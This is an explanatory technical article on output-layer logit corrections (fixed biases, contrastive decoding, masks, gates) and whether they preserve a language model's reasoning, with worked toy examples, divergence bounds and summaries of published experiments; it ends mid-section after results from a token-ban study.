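# Does training-free output-layer correction preserve a language model's reasoning, and how should such claims be tested?

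## What is an output-layer correction, and what does "reasoning is preserved" mean?

An output-layer correction is a rule that changes a language model's next-token scores while the model generates text, but leaves its weights and internal activations alone. Researchers and developers use such rules to reduce social bias, keep a model from inventing facts, control style or toxicity, force output into a required format and shorten long answers. Many of the rules need no training, so they are easy to try on a model that somebody else built. Their proponents often add that the model still reasons as well as it did before. This preservation claim is separate from the claim that the correction works, and people use it in three senses, so it can be true in one sense and false in another.

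### From scores to a token

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model takes the prompt and the text so far and gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z(v)}}{\sum_u e^{z(u)}}$$

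Here $z(v)$ is the logit of token $v$. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, with logits 3, 2 and 0. Their exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 1, so the probabilities are 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%.

A decoding rule then picks one token. Greedy decoding always picks the highest-scoring token, here a. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it picks b about one time in four. After the chosen token is added to the text, the model computes new logits for the next step.

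Most samplers also reshape the probabilities before drawing a token. Dividing all logits by a temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, and sampling approaches greedy decoding as the temperature approaches 0 (*From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, 2024). Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *DoubtLess* (2026) gives the recommended settings for the Qwen3 reasoning models as a temperature of 0.6, a k of 20 and a p of 0.95. Even without a correction, the same weights produce different text under these settings than under greedy decoding, so any comparison with "the base model" needs to specify the decoding rule.

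### The general form

Every output-layer correction replaces the logit $z_t(v)$ at step $t$ with

$$z'_t(v) = z_t(v) + b_t(v)$$

The added term $b_t(v)$ may depend on the token, the prompt, the text so far and the logits. In terms of probabilities, the correction multiplies each token's original probability $p_t(v)$ by $e^{b_t(v)}$, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Adding the same number to every logit has no effect, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Lowering only one token's logit raises the probability of every other token, including tokens the rule's designer never considered.

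In the toy vocabulary, suppose a correction lowers the logit of a:

| Change to the logit of a | P(a) | P(b) | P(c) | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% | a |
| −0.5 | 59.2% | 35.9% | 4.9% | a |
| −1.5 | 34.8% | 57.4% | 7.8% | b |

The gap between the top two logits is 1, so raising the second by 0.5 relative to the first doesn't change which token greedy decoding picks, but raising it by 1.5 does.

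The effect of a bias on a token's probability depends on both the size of the bias and the token's original probability. *Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling* (2024) illustrates this with watermarks, hidden statistical marks in generated text that many schemes create by adding a constant to selected logits. In a vocabulary of two tokens, where one has probability 0.90, adding 1 to that token's logit raises its probability to 0.96. Adding 1 to the other token's logit instead raises that token's probability from 0.10 to 0.23. If a fair coin decides which token gets the bonus, these changes do not cancel out, and the likelier token's average probability falls from 0.90 to 0.86. *Watermarkability* (2026) gives the same dependence for any chosen set of tokens.

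### The main kinds of correction

The simplest rule gives each token a fixed bias, the same at every step of every text:

$$b_t(v) = \delta(v)$$

Commercial interfaces often offer this as a "logit bias" setting. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, work out what such a vector can and cannot do. They start from a reward, such as 1 for a correct final answer, and derive the best correction that stays close to the base model. The correction for each candidate token depends on how well the text would score if that token came next and the base model wrote the rest, so it changes with the prompt and the text so far. A fixed vector can match this ideal correction only if the correction splits into a part that depends only on the token and a part that depends only on the context. Stopping cues and formatting habits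 may come close to this. Digits do not, because whether "7" is the right next token depends on the sum.

Word statistics offer a way to choose the bias. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, count how often each token occurs in text with a wanted property, such as politeness, and in text without it. They turn the counts into a log-odds score and divide by its standard error, so that rare words do not get extreme scores by accident. At each step their method takes the model's 100 most probable tokens, picks the half with the highest scores, which makes up the favoured set $F_t$, and gives each of those the same bonus:

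$$b_t(v) = \delta \ \text{ if } v \in F_t, \quad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The context enters only through the list of 100 candidates. Whether a polite word suits the argument in progress plays no further part.

Other methods fit the bias to a sample of data. For each token, *Less Loss, Fixed Weights* (2026) subtracts the logarithm of the model's average predicted frequency from the logarithm of the target frequency, adds the result to the token's bias, and repeats. If the model predicts a token twice as often as the target, the first round lowers that token's bias by about 0.69. *RBCorr* (2026) uses a calibration set to correct a model's habitual preference among a much smaller set of tokens, the answer labels of fixed-response questions.

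Contrastive decoding takes its bias from a second set of logits. In the original version, by Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, a large "expert" model and a small "amateur" model score the same text, and the method prefers tokens to which the expert gives much more probability than the amateur does. The reasoning is that small models show faults such as repetition more strongly, so subtracting their scores should subtract the faults. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put the rule in terms of logits, with a correction strength $\beta$:

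$$z'(v) = z_{\text{expert}}(v) + \beta\,\big(z_{\text{expert}}(v) - z_{\text{amateur}}(v)\big)$$

Small models also get a great deal right, and the subtraction does harm where they do. Li and colleagues give the example of the token "NetMessage" in a passage about Barack Obama's birthplace and birth year. The expert gives it a probability of only $3 \times 10^{-9}$, but that is tens of thousands of times the amateur's figure, so the nonsense token gets the highest contrast score. The opposite failure occurs after "unic", where both models are almost certain that "orn" follows. The contrast score for "orn" is then close to zero, and a bad continuation can score higher.

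Their remedy is the plausibility constraint, which removes every token whose expert probability is below a set fraction $\alpha$ of the top token's:

$$p_{\text{expert}}(v) \ge \alpha \max_u p_{\text{expert}}(u)$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.1. In the toy vocabulary, this puts the cut-off at 7.05%, which removes c. If the amateur gives a the same logit of 3 but gives b only 0, a strength of $\beta = 1$ leaves a at 3 and raises b to 4, so greedy decoding switches to b. The constraint protects steps where the expert is confident. Once the top token has more than about 91% of the probability, no other token can reach a tenth of that, so only the top token remains and the contrast cannot change the choice. The constraint gives much less protection when several tokens pass the cut-off.

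The second set of logits can also come from the same model with a degraded or altered input. To reduce stereotyped answers, *Beyond Hidden-Layer Manipulation* (Xia, 2025) runs the model once with a biasing context and once without it, then subtracts $\gamma$ times the difference between the two sets of logits from the logits with context. A filter keeps only the 20 highest-scoring tokens from the run with context. At $\gamma = 1$, the corrected logits equal those of the run without context, so the correction removes any useful facts the context contributed to the logits as well as any stereotypes.

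A hard mask removes tokens outright:

$$b_t(v) = 0 \ \text{ if } v \text{ is allowed}, \quad \text{and } -\infty \text{ otherwise}$$

Top-k sampling, the plausibility constraint and the ban lists in commercial interfaces are all masks of this type. *GRID* (2026) masks tokens that would break the grammar of a database query. *Decoding-Level Taboo* (2026) masks the model's most probable tokens at the start of words as a stress test.

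A large finite penalty has nearly the same effect as a mask. *CALM* (2026), a method for shortening overlong reasoning, waits until the model's trial answer has stayed the same for several steps, then lowers the logits of tokens that would start another round of work. Its hard version applies a constant penalty, and its soft version applies a progressive one. A bias of −10 multiplies a token's unnormalized probability by about 0.000045, so a token that had a 50% chance of being drawn would appear about once in 22,000 draws.

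### Training-free rules and trained modules

All the rules so far are training-free, meaning that obtaining them requires no gradient training. A training-free rule can still involve quite a lot of fitting. Cohen and colleagues, for example, estimate one number for every token in the vocabulary from sampled answers and their rewards. Contrastive decoding runs an extra, existing model.

Small trained modules on a frozen model fit the same general formula but belong in a different category. *Safe Error Correction for Language Models* (Kishore, 2026) trains a network of about 34 million parameters that reads the base model's last internal state and outputs a correction to every logit. The training objective penalizes the KL divergence between the base and corrected distributions, a measure of how much they differ, so the module also learns to stay close to the base model. In a training-free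 rule, only the correction strength, the candidate filter and the trigger keep the output close to the base model. A result for a trained module therefore does not carry over to a constant bias or a contrast, even though all three leave the base model's weights frozen.

### Three meanings of "preserved"

In its strictest sense, preservation means that every possible output keeps the probability it had under the base model. Some decoding methods achieve this. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts tokens and a large model accepts or rejects them, which saves time. *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm* (2024) proves that any sequence of tokens has the same probability under this method as under the large model alone.

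An output-layer correction cannot meet this standard on its target, because a correction that did would have no effect there. Whether it can meet the standard elsewhere depends on the kind of correction. A fixed bias fails everywhere, because softmax gives every token some probability, so a finite bias that differs between tokens shifts the distribution at every step, whether the model is writing a job reference or a proof. A rule with a trigger can meet the standard outside its target by adding exactly zero there, provided the trigger never fires by mistake.

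KL divergence measures how far a correction misses the standard at a given step:

$$D(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_v p(v) \ln \frac{p(v)}{p'(v)}$$

This quantity is about 0.028 nats for the push of −0.5 in the table. It is infinite whenever a hard mask removes a token, because the base model gives that token some probability and the corrected model gives it none.

In a looser sense, reasoning is preserved if the model still answers the same test items correctly. This can hold even when the distribution has changed. In the toy vocabulary, let a, b and c be the options in an exam question, with a correct, and let the correction be the push of −0.5. Greedy decoding picks a with or without the correction, though the correction narrows a's lead. On a hundred questions with those same logits, greedy decoding would give 100 correct answers in both conditions, but a user who samples would get a wrong answer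 41% of the time instead of 29%.

Equal average accuracy is weaker still. Suppose the base model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and the corrected model gets 8 of those wrong but 8 others right. Accuracy is 70% both times, but 16 answers have switched between right and wrong. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) calls these changes flips. The paper studies compressed models, which take less memory to store, but the definition applies directly to corrected models. It separates capability metrics such as accuracy, which rate a model on its own, from distance metrics such as flips and KL divergence, which compare it with the original. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), also about compression, makes the same distinction between net and gross change.

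For a claim about reasoning, which questions flip matters as much as how many. If the 8 lost questions all needed several steps of deduction and the 8 gained ones needed only recall, the model's reasoning got worse even though its accuracy stayed the same. Perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts text, can also hide such losses because it averages over tokens, so gains on some can offset losses on others.

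The remaining sense concerns what the model can still do given enough attempts. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, call this capability, as opposed to accuracy on a single try. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on one attempt, it solves it at least once in $k$ independent attempts with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, averaged over a set of problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) estimates it for models before and after reinforcement learning by drawing $n$ answers per problem, counting the $c$ correct ones, and computing the share of all possible groups of $k$ answers that contain at least one correct answer: $1 - \binom{n-c}{k} / \binom{n}{k}$.

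A correction can change a model's greedy answer without removing the capability behind the original one. Under the push of −1.5, the greedy choice flips from a to b, but a keeps a probability of 34.8%, so ten draws will include it at least once 98.6% of the time. A correction can also raise average accuracy while removing a capability. If the base model solves one problem on 50% of attempts and another on 5%, a correction that changes these rates to 60% and 0% raises average accuracy from 27.5% to 30%. It also cuts pass@64 from about 98% to 50%, because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

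A hard mask can reduce a model's success rate on a problem to exactly zero if every correct solution needs a forbidden token. In theory, a finite bias cannot, so Kim and colleagues count a problem as within a model's capability only if the success rate exceeds a small threshold, typically between 0.1% and 1%. By that standard, a bias of −10 on an essential token can put a problem outside the model's capability, just as a ban would.

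### Why the claim matters in deployment

A company that deploys a correction usually applies it to every request, including those unrelated to the fault it was meant to fix. In the typical case, as Cohen and colleagues describe it, an organisation can reach a model only through an API, cannot retrain it, and wants shorter answers, stricter formatting or better accuracy on its own confidential data. A single vector of biases suits such an organisation because it is easy to store and audit. Published benchmark scores were measured on the uncorrected model, so they apply to the deployed system only if the correction does preserve reasoning. Kishore prefers a correction that repairs fewer errors and leaves the model dependable to one that repairs more but damages general reasoning.

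How strong a claim a deployer needs depends on the use. A service that returns one greedy answer per question must still answer the same questions correctly after the correction, though Dutta and colleagues allow that accuracy alone may be enough when its questions closely resemble the benchmark. A coding or mathematics system that samples many attempts and keeps the one that passes a checker can tolerate a lower success rate per attempt, but it fails on any problem whose rate falls to nearly zero. A team that wants to swap the corrected model into an existing product without retesting the rest of the product needs the model's output distribution to stay nearly unchanged outside the behavior the correction targets.

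## Can reasoning change when no weight has changed?

Reasoning can change even when the weights do not, because each token a model generates also depends on the text before it. Once a correction changes one token, the model generates later tokens from different text.

### The frozen-weights argument

Retraining a model on a narrow task can overwrite abilities it had before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. An output-layer correction leaves the weights frozen, so it overwrites nothing, or as Kishore puts it, "there is nothing to forget". *ReasonCACHE* (2026), which steers a frozen model with learned prefixes rather than logits, makes the same argument. It reports how much ordinary fine-tuning lowers scores on three general benchmarks, but leaves its prefixes out of the comparison because removing them restores the original model exactly.

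Leaving the weights frozen makes a correction reversible, but a preservation claim is about how the model performs while the correction is on. Besides the correction module, Kishore trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights inside the network that leaves the original weights frozen. With the adapter active, accuracy fell from 62.5% to 32% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and from 72% to 55% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. With the correction module, accuracy did not fall on either test. Since both add-ons left the original weights frozen, freezing them cannot explain why the module preserved accuracy.

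Adding to the logits can also improve reasoning. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) computed the difference between a small model's logits after and before training for long reasoning, then added it to the logits of the much larger Qwen2.5-32B. With no change to its weights, the large model's average over six mathematics, science and coding benchmarks rose from 35.0% to 42.5%, although the small reasoning model averaged only 33.1% on its own. A constant bias carries no information from a second model, so there is no reason to expect similar gains from one. But since added logits can raise reasoning scores while the weights stay fixed, other added logits could lower them.

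The mechanism is visible in the probability of a whole text $y$ given a prompt $x$, which is a product over steps:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The weights fix the function $p$, but its inputs include the tokens already written, $y_{<t}$. Once a correction changes a token, every later step applies the same function to a different input, so the model's internal activations differ too, even though the correction doesn't modify them directly.

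### When greedy decoding switches tokens

Suppose $a$ is the base model's top token at some step. With a correction $b$, greedy decoding picks a different token exactly when some other token $v$ satisfies

$$b(v) - b(a) > z(a) - z(v)$$

For a correction $b$ to put token $v$ ahead of token $a$, the difference in correction, $b(v) - b(a)$, must exceed the gap in logits, $z(a) - z(v)$. This follows from rearranging $z(v) + b(v) > z(a) + b(a)$. The outcome of an exact tie depends on the software's tie-breaking rule. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) proves the equivalent statement for logits that differ through rounding.

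The gap between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.405$. Adding a bias of 0.5 to the second token's logit is enough to make greedy decoding choose it, and the probabilities become 47.6% and 52.4%. Sampling then picks the second token 12 percentage points more often, while greedy decoding goes from never picking it at this step to always picking it. If the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01, the gap would be 4.6 and the same bias would not change the greedy choice. A bias of 0.5 on one token can make it the top choice only if it already has more than 61% of the top token's probability. If the rule also lowers the top token's logit by 0.5, the threshold drops to 37%.

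Very small changes to the logits can change a model's answers. Du and colleagues ran the same models with greedy decoding in two 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16, which round differently. In TinyLlama-1.1B, the rounding moved a typical logit by about 0.026, yet 59 of 100 answers to problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, differed. The chosen token changed mostly at steps where the top two tokens were nearly tied, and one changed token often altered much of the text after it. With Qwen2.5-3B, 19 of 100 answers flipped between right and wrong, 9 in one direction and 10 in the other, so accuracy moved only from 27% to 28%. With Llama-3.2-3B, which solved 66% of the problems, only 2% flipped. Flips may be most common on problems a model can barely solve, but two models are too few to establish a pattern.

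Rounding is an imperfect substitute for an output-layer correction because it disturbs every layer of the network. It also has no preferred direction, which may be why the 9 and the 10 nearly cancelled. A bias pushes the same tokens in the same direction at every step, so there is less reason to expect its gains and losses to balance.

### How small shifts add up under sampling

Sampling has no threshold. Every shift in the probabilities counts a little, and the shifts accumulate over the text. The chain rule for KL divergence, which Cohen and colleagues use in their derivation, makes this exact. If $P$ and $P'$ are the base and corrected distributions over whole texts, then

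$$D(P \,\|\, P') = \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim P}\Big[\sum_{t} D(p_t \,\|\, p'_t)\Big]$$

If the divergence averages $\kappa$ nats per token over texts that the base model writes, and every text has $T$ tokens, the total divergence is $\kappa T$ nats.

Pinsker's inequality then limits how far the probability of any event can move: by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. Let the event be "the text ends in the correct answer", and the inequality becomes a cap on the change in accuracy:

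$$|\text{accuracy}' - \text{accuracy}| \le \sqrt{\kappa T / 2}$$

At 0.001 nats per token, the cap grows with length as follows:

| Length of answer | Total KL divergence | Largest possible change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.001 nats | 2.2 points |
| 200 tokens | 0.2 nats | 31.6 points |
| 2,000 tokens | 2 nats | 100 points |
| 10,000 tokens | 10 nats | no limit from the formula |

A divergence small enough to guarantee almost no change on a multiple-choice test with one-token answers therefore gives no such guarantee for a long chain of reasoning. The mean divergence would have to stay below 0.00000008 nats per token to keep the cap at 2 points over 10,000 tokens. The push of −0.5 in the toy vocabulary produces a divergence of 0.028 nats, and if every step diverged that much, the cap would reach 100 points after about 71 tokens.

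This cap is a worst case, since it allows for every shift in probability to work against the correct answer. A constructed task can come close to this. Suppose each of 201 tokens is one of two equally likely words, and the answer counts as correct if the first word is in the majority. Lowering that word's probability from 50% to 47.8% produces a divergence of 0.001 nats per token and cuts accuracy from 50% to about 26%, which is most of the drop the cap allows. In real text, much of the divergence comes from shifts that don't affect the answer, and some shifts make a correct answer more likely.

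The cap also applies only to sampling. If two tokens each have a probability close to 50% and their logits differ by 0.001, adding a bias of 0.002 to the runner-up produces a divergence of about half a millionth of a nat, but greedy decoding will always pick the runner-up instead. The divergence also has to be computed from the probabilities the deployed system samples from. If the system adds the bias before dividing the logits by a temperature of 0.6, the effective bias is 1.67 times larger.

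### Why the actual loss is usually smaller

Many switched tokens only change the wording. When Du and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B write programs in both number formats, only 26.2% of the texts matched token for token, but 97.6% of the programs gave the same result on the tests. For TinyLlama on GSM8K, 41% of the answers matched exactly and 58% reached the same final number.

Models can also recover from a wrong step. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, disturbed the chains of thought of nine open reasoning models, for example by inserting false facts, random characters or unrelated text, and let each model continue. Most models still reached the correct answer nearly every time, though disturbances early in the chain did more harm. The experiment used only problems that every model had already solved, so it probably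 overstates recovery on hard ones. Inserting an unrelated encyclopedia paragraph made the reasoning more than three times as long, on average across the models, so a correction could leave accuracy unchanged and still make each answer take much more computation.

How well a model recovers from an error in its reasoning depends heavily on the model. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had each model write the first 100 tokens of a solution, inserted an error such as a moved decimal point, and let the model finish. On GSM8K, the accuracy of the large reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell from 96.4% to 89.3%. LLaMA 3.3 70B fell from 96.4% to 43.1%, and the small model Command R7B fell from 88.0% to 10.8%. An outright error is a harsher test than a changed word, but these results make it risky to assume that a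 preservation result from a large reasoning model holds for a small one.

Models can recover from an error without correcting it in the text. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when an error was inserted into their reasoning, models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 left it uncorrected but still gave the correct final answer in 55% to 78% of GSM8K cases. They corrected the error openly in fewer than 6% of cases.

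When a model openly corrects its reasoning, it often starts with a word such as "wait", and a logit correction can make such words rarer. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase a chain's opening steps, the paraphrase kept the meaning but removed most expressions of doubt. The models then continued in the same confident style, and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other disturbance, including false facts. Adding "Wait" after a disturbance improved recovery in most cases. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reports that four smaller models fixed fewer than 40% of errors even when told where the error was, but that inserting words of uncertainty steered them away from wrong paths. A logit correction that favours assertive language, or one like CALM that deliberately suppresses the start of another round of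 work, may therefore make a model less able to recover from errors the correction causes. Masking doubt words during reasoning would test this directly.

### The steps where reasoning branches

A correction has the most room to act where the model is undecided. Entropy measures how undecided it is at a given step:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \ln p(v)$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) computed it for more than a million tokens that the reasoning model Qwen3-8B wrote while solving problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition for school students. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% were above 0.672. The step with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 has an entropy of 0.673, just inside that top 20%.

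The tokens with the highest average entropy were mostly words that change the direction of an argument, such as "however", "suppose", "since" and "wait". Those with the lowest were word endings and pieces of formulas. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens forks, and tested them by changing the temperature at forks separately from the temperature everywhere else. Lowering the temperature at forks reduced AIME scores much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it elsewhere could turn the output into nonsense, while raising it at forks did far less harm. Because temperature changes the logits, this is direct evidence that the same kind of logit change has different effects at different positions. The confident steps also matter, because switching their tokens can do serious harm, even though they are hard to switch.

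High entropy does not always mark a decision that affects the reasoning, though. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a step where the model could write either "company" or "company's", which raises the entropy without changing the argument. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens help plan the solution. That study counts the top 30% of tokens as high-entropy, so these planning tokens make up less than 3% of the text. In a 10,000-token answer, that could still be almost 300 tokens.

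Two experiments seem to give conflicting results on how much the choice between plausible tokens matters. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The two versions gave nearly the same probabilities at more than 98% of positions. The team then generated answers with the trained version, but used the original version's token at steps where the probabilities differed sharply. Replacing fewer than 30 tokens per answer lowered accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems from about 25% to about 8%, the original version's level. Most of the substituted tokens looked reasonable to a human reader.

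Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, found little if any loss of accuracy when they replaced Qwen3-1.7B's normal sampling with a random pick among all tokens that had at least 1% probability. They did this at up to 64 high-entropy steps per answer. Accuracy was 51.8% with the random picks and 50.2% with normal sampling, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.0 to +5.3 points.

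The models and problems differ, but the most likely explanation is which continuations the changes favoured. A random pick favours good and bad continuations about equally. The Qwen team's swaps always favoured the choices of a version that reasons worse, at the steps where that version disagreed most. A logit correction falls between the two because it consistently favours the same kinds of tokens but isn't aimed at bad reasoning. How much damage it does depends on whether those tokens also tend to lead to wrong answers, which can't be determined from frozen weights or a low average divergence.

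### When one constant bias can equal the ideal correction

Cohen and colleagues' condition, that the ideal correction must split into a token part and a context part, shows how hard it is for a constant bias to favour the right tokens. In their accuracy method, the ideal correction to the logit of $v$ is $\ln Z(x, y_{<t}, v)$, where $Z$ is the chance that the base model reaches a correct final answer after writing $v$. A constant vector $\delta$ matches it everywhere if

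$$\ln Z(x, y_{<t}, v) = \delta(v) + c_t(x, y_{<t})$$

for every prompt, every reachable text so far and every token. Softmax cancels $c_t$, so the condition requires that the advantage of one token over another be the same in every context.

Two sums illustrate the failure for digits. Suppose that after "3 + 4 =" the chance of a correct answer is 0.9 if the model writes "7" and 0.1 if it writes "8". The ideal correction then favours "7" over "8" by $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. After "3 + 5 =" the chances are reversed, and the ideal correction favours "8" by the same amount. The best single correction for both contexts is no correction at all, because favouring either digit would help one sum and hurt the other.

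Words like "thus" and "wait" are less clear-cut, but there is some data. For each of 500 unfinished solutions, Yang and colleagues took the plausible next tokens and sampled 128 continuations from each. Within a solution, the best and worst candidates differed by 7.3 points in eventual success on average. Part of that gap is noise, since a success rate estimated from 128 samples has a standard error of up to 4.4 points. They then tried to predict which of two candidates would do better, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Predictions from the token's identity alone scored 52.2, and predictions from the model's internal state after reading the token in context scored 58.7. Both scores are low, but most of the small signal came from the context, and a constant bias does not vary with context.

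Cohen and colleagues also cover the case where the condition holds only approximately. If the ideal correction stays within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the constant one at every step, the constant bias improves the expected reward by at least

$$\frac{V_0}{R}\left(1 - e^{-R/\tau}\right) - R\,\varepsilon\sqrt{T/8}$$

Here $R$ is the largest possible reward, $\tau$ sets how close the ideal correction stays to the base model, and $V_0$ is the variance of the reward across the base model's answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. For a reward of 0 or 1, $V_0$ is at most 0.25. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the subtracted term reaches 0.25 at 50 tokens, so beyond that length the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement. The bias may still help, as it did in the paper's experiments. But according to the paper, the learned bias favours layout, digits and stopping cues, and cannot supply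 the correct reasoning content.

All of this concerns a bias designed to improve accuracy. If a bias designed to reduce stereotypes or hallucination is claimed to preserve reasoning, it should ideally make no correction on an algebra problem, but a bias that acts at every step cannot avoid making one.

### Do the usual safeguards close the gap?

The simplest safeguard is a small correction strength. For small biases, the KL divergence at a step is about half the variance of the bias under the model's own probabilities, so halving the strength cuts the divergence to a quarter and halves the cap on accuracy change. But the cap grows with the square root of the length, so a 10,000-token answer needs a strength about seven times smaller than a 200-token answer for the same guarantee. Under greedy decoding, a smaller strength makes switches rarer, but they can still happen. In *Give Me FP32 or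 Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of graphics processor, processor count and batch size, where only rounding differed. On the 2024 AIME problems, the standard deviation was 9 points for accuracy and about 9,000 tokens for answer length. Both variations disappeared with 32-bit arithmetic. AIME has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 1 point. In one example, two runs chose different words where "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%, a gap that a bias of 0.13 would close.

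A plausibility constraint does little at a fork. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, a cut-off at one tenth of the higher probability is 6%, so both survive. The swaps in *Sparse but Critical* suggest that this weakness matters. Where the predictions of the trained and untrained versions of the model differed strongly, the trained version's top token was among the untrained version's top three more than 90% of the time. Much of the difference between good and bad reasoning lay among tokens that both versions ranked highly, and a filter against implausible tokens isn't designed to choose between them.

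A KL penalty like the one in Kishore's trained module applies to an average over tokens, which can stay low even when the correction changes the few steps that matter. Consider a 1,000-token answer with a mean divergence of 0.001 nats, or 1 nat in total. All of it could come from ten steps where the correction turned a 60–40 preference between two tokens into 38–62, with the other 990 steps unchanged. Kishore's results also don't show that the penalty protected anything. A version with a tenth of the penalty weight had the same MMLU score, but it also had a larger module and longer training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

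A gate, which applies the correction only under some condition, can give a guarantee if that condition is well chosen. Du and colleagues show the benefit of leaving other steps alone. Recomputing the logits more precisely only at near-ties raised the share of identical GSM8K answers from 41% to 63%. Recomputing them at every step took about two and a half times as long and reached only 60%, because the unnecessary changes caused new differences later in the text. But a gate that responds to uncertainty switches on where the reasoning can branch. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) describes an existing method that deliberately applies guidance at high-entropy positions to change the reasoning. To preserve reasoning, the gate should respond to the target of the correction, for example a prompt that asks for a judgement about a person. Kishore's module also has a component called a gate, but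 it is a single learned number that scales the correction equally in every context, so it never switches off.

With a true on-off gate, the corrected and uncorrected runs are identical until the gate first opens. So accuracy can change by no more than the share of base-model answers in which the gate would open at least once, whether the model uses greedy decoding or sampling. If a gate decides once per prompt and opens by mistake on 1% of reasoning problems, accuracy on those problems can change by at most 1 percentage point, however long the answers are. A gate that decides at every token is much more likely to open at some point in an answer. If it has an independent 0.1% chance of opening at each token, it opens in 18% of 200-token answers and nearly all 10,000-token answers. A developer can measure this share by running the base model on reasoning problems and counting the answers in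 which the gate would have opened.

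## What has been measured when logits are altered during reasoning?

The effects of altering logits during reasoning range from near-total collapse in scores to gains of several points. The effect depends partly on the size of the alteration, but also on the position of the altered tokens and on the model. The same rule can barely lower one model's scores but drastically lower those of another model of similar size.

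### Banning the model's preferred word

*Decoding-Level Taboo* is the clearest test of how reasoning responds to increasing interference. The method intervenes only when the model's most probable token would start a new word. It then bans the top $i$ tokens, and greedy decoding picks the next one in the ranking. The experiments use $i$ values of 1, 2, 4 and 8. The prompt stays the same, so a fall in accuracy comes from the changed logits and not from a new instruction.

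Their main measure is retention, the percentage of problems a model solves under ordinary greedy decoding that it still solves under the ban. Retention counts losses but not gains, so a model that loses 8 of its 70 correct answers has a retention of 89%, even if it also solves 8 problems it previously missed.

The experiment covers four model families, each before and after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. These are the results on GSM8K for models with 7 to 12 billion parameters:

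| Model | Before tuning, top token banned | After tuning, top token banned | After tuning, top 8 banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 48% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 15% | 45% | 16% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 90% | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 16% | about 5% |

Larger models generally keep more of their accuracy when the top token is banned, but the gains are not steady. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models retain 6% of their normal accuracy at 0.5 billion parameters, 93% at 32 billion and 85% at 72 billion. Llama models catch up only at larger sizes. At 70 billion parameters, Llama retains 36% before instruction tuning and 75% after. The runs on the largest models used only 100 problems each, so differences of a few points between them mean little.

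In the Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families, the tuned models kept more of their correct answers than the untuned ones, even though they took a larger push per ban. The authors measure each push in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the preferred token's probability to that of the token the model had to use instead. For example, replacing an 80% token with a 10% token is a push of 3 bits. The authors suggest that tuning teaches a model to find another valid route when its first choice is banned.

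The authors read the outputs of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 64 problems that it solved normally but failed when the top token was banned. Most often, the model never stated a final answer, or it repeated a short fragment until it ran out of tokens. In one case, it had to average 30 and 20 and repeated the same few divisions without finishing. Confident wrong answers were less common, and most of the failures were not arithmetic errors.

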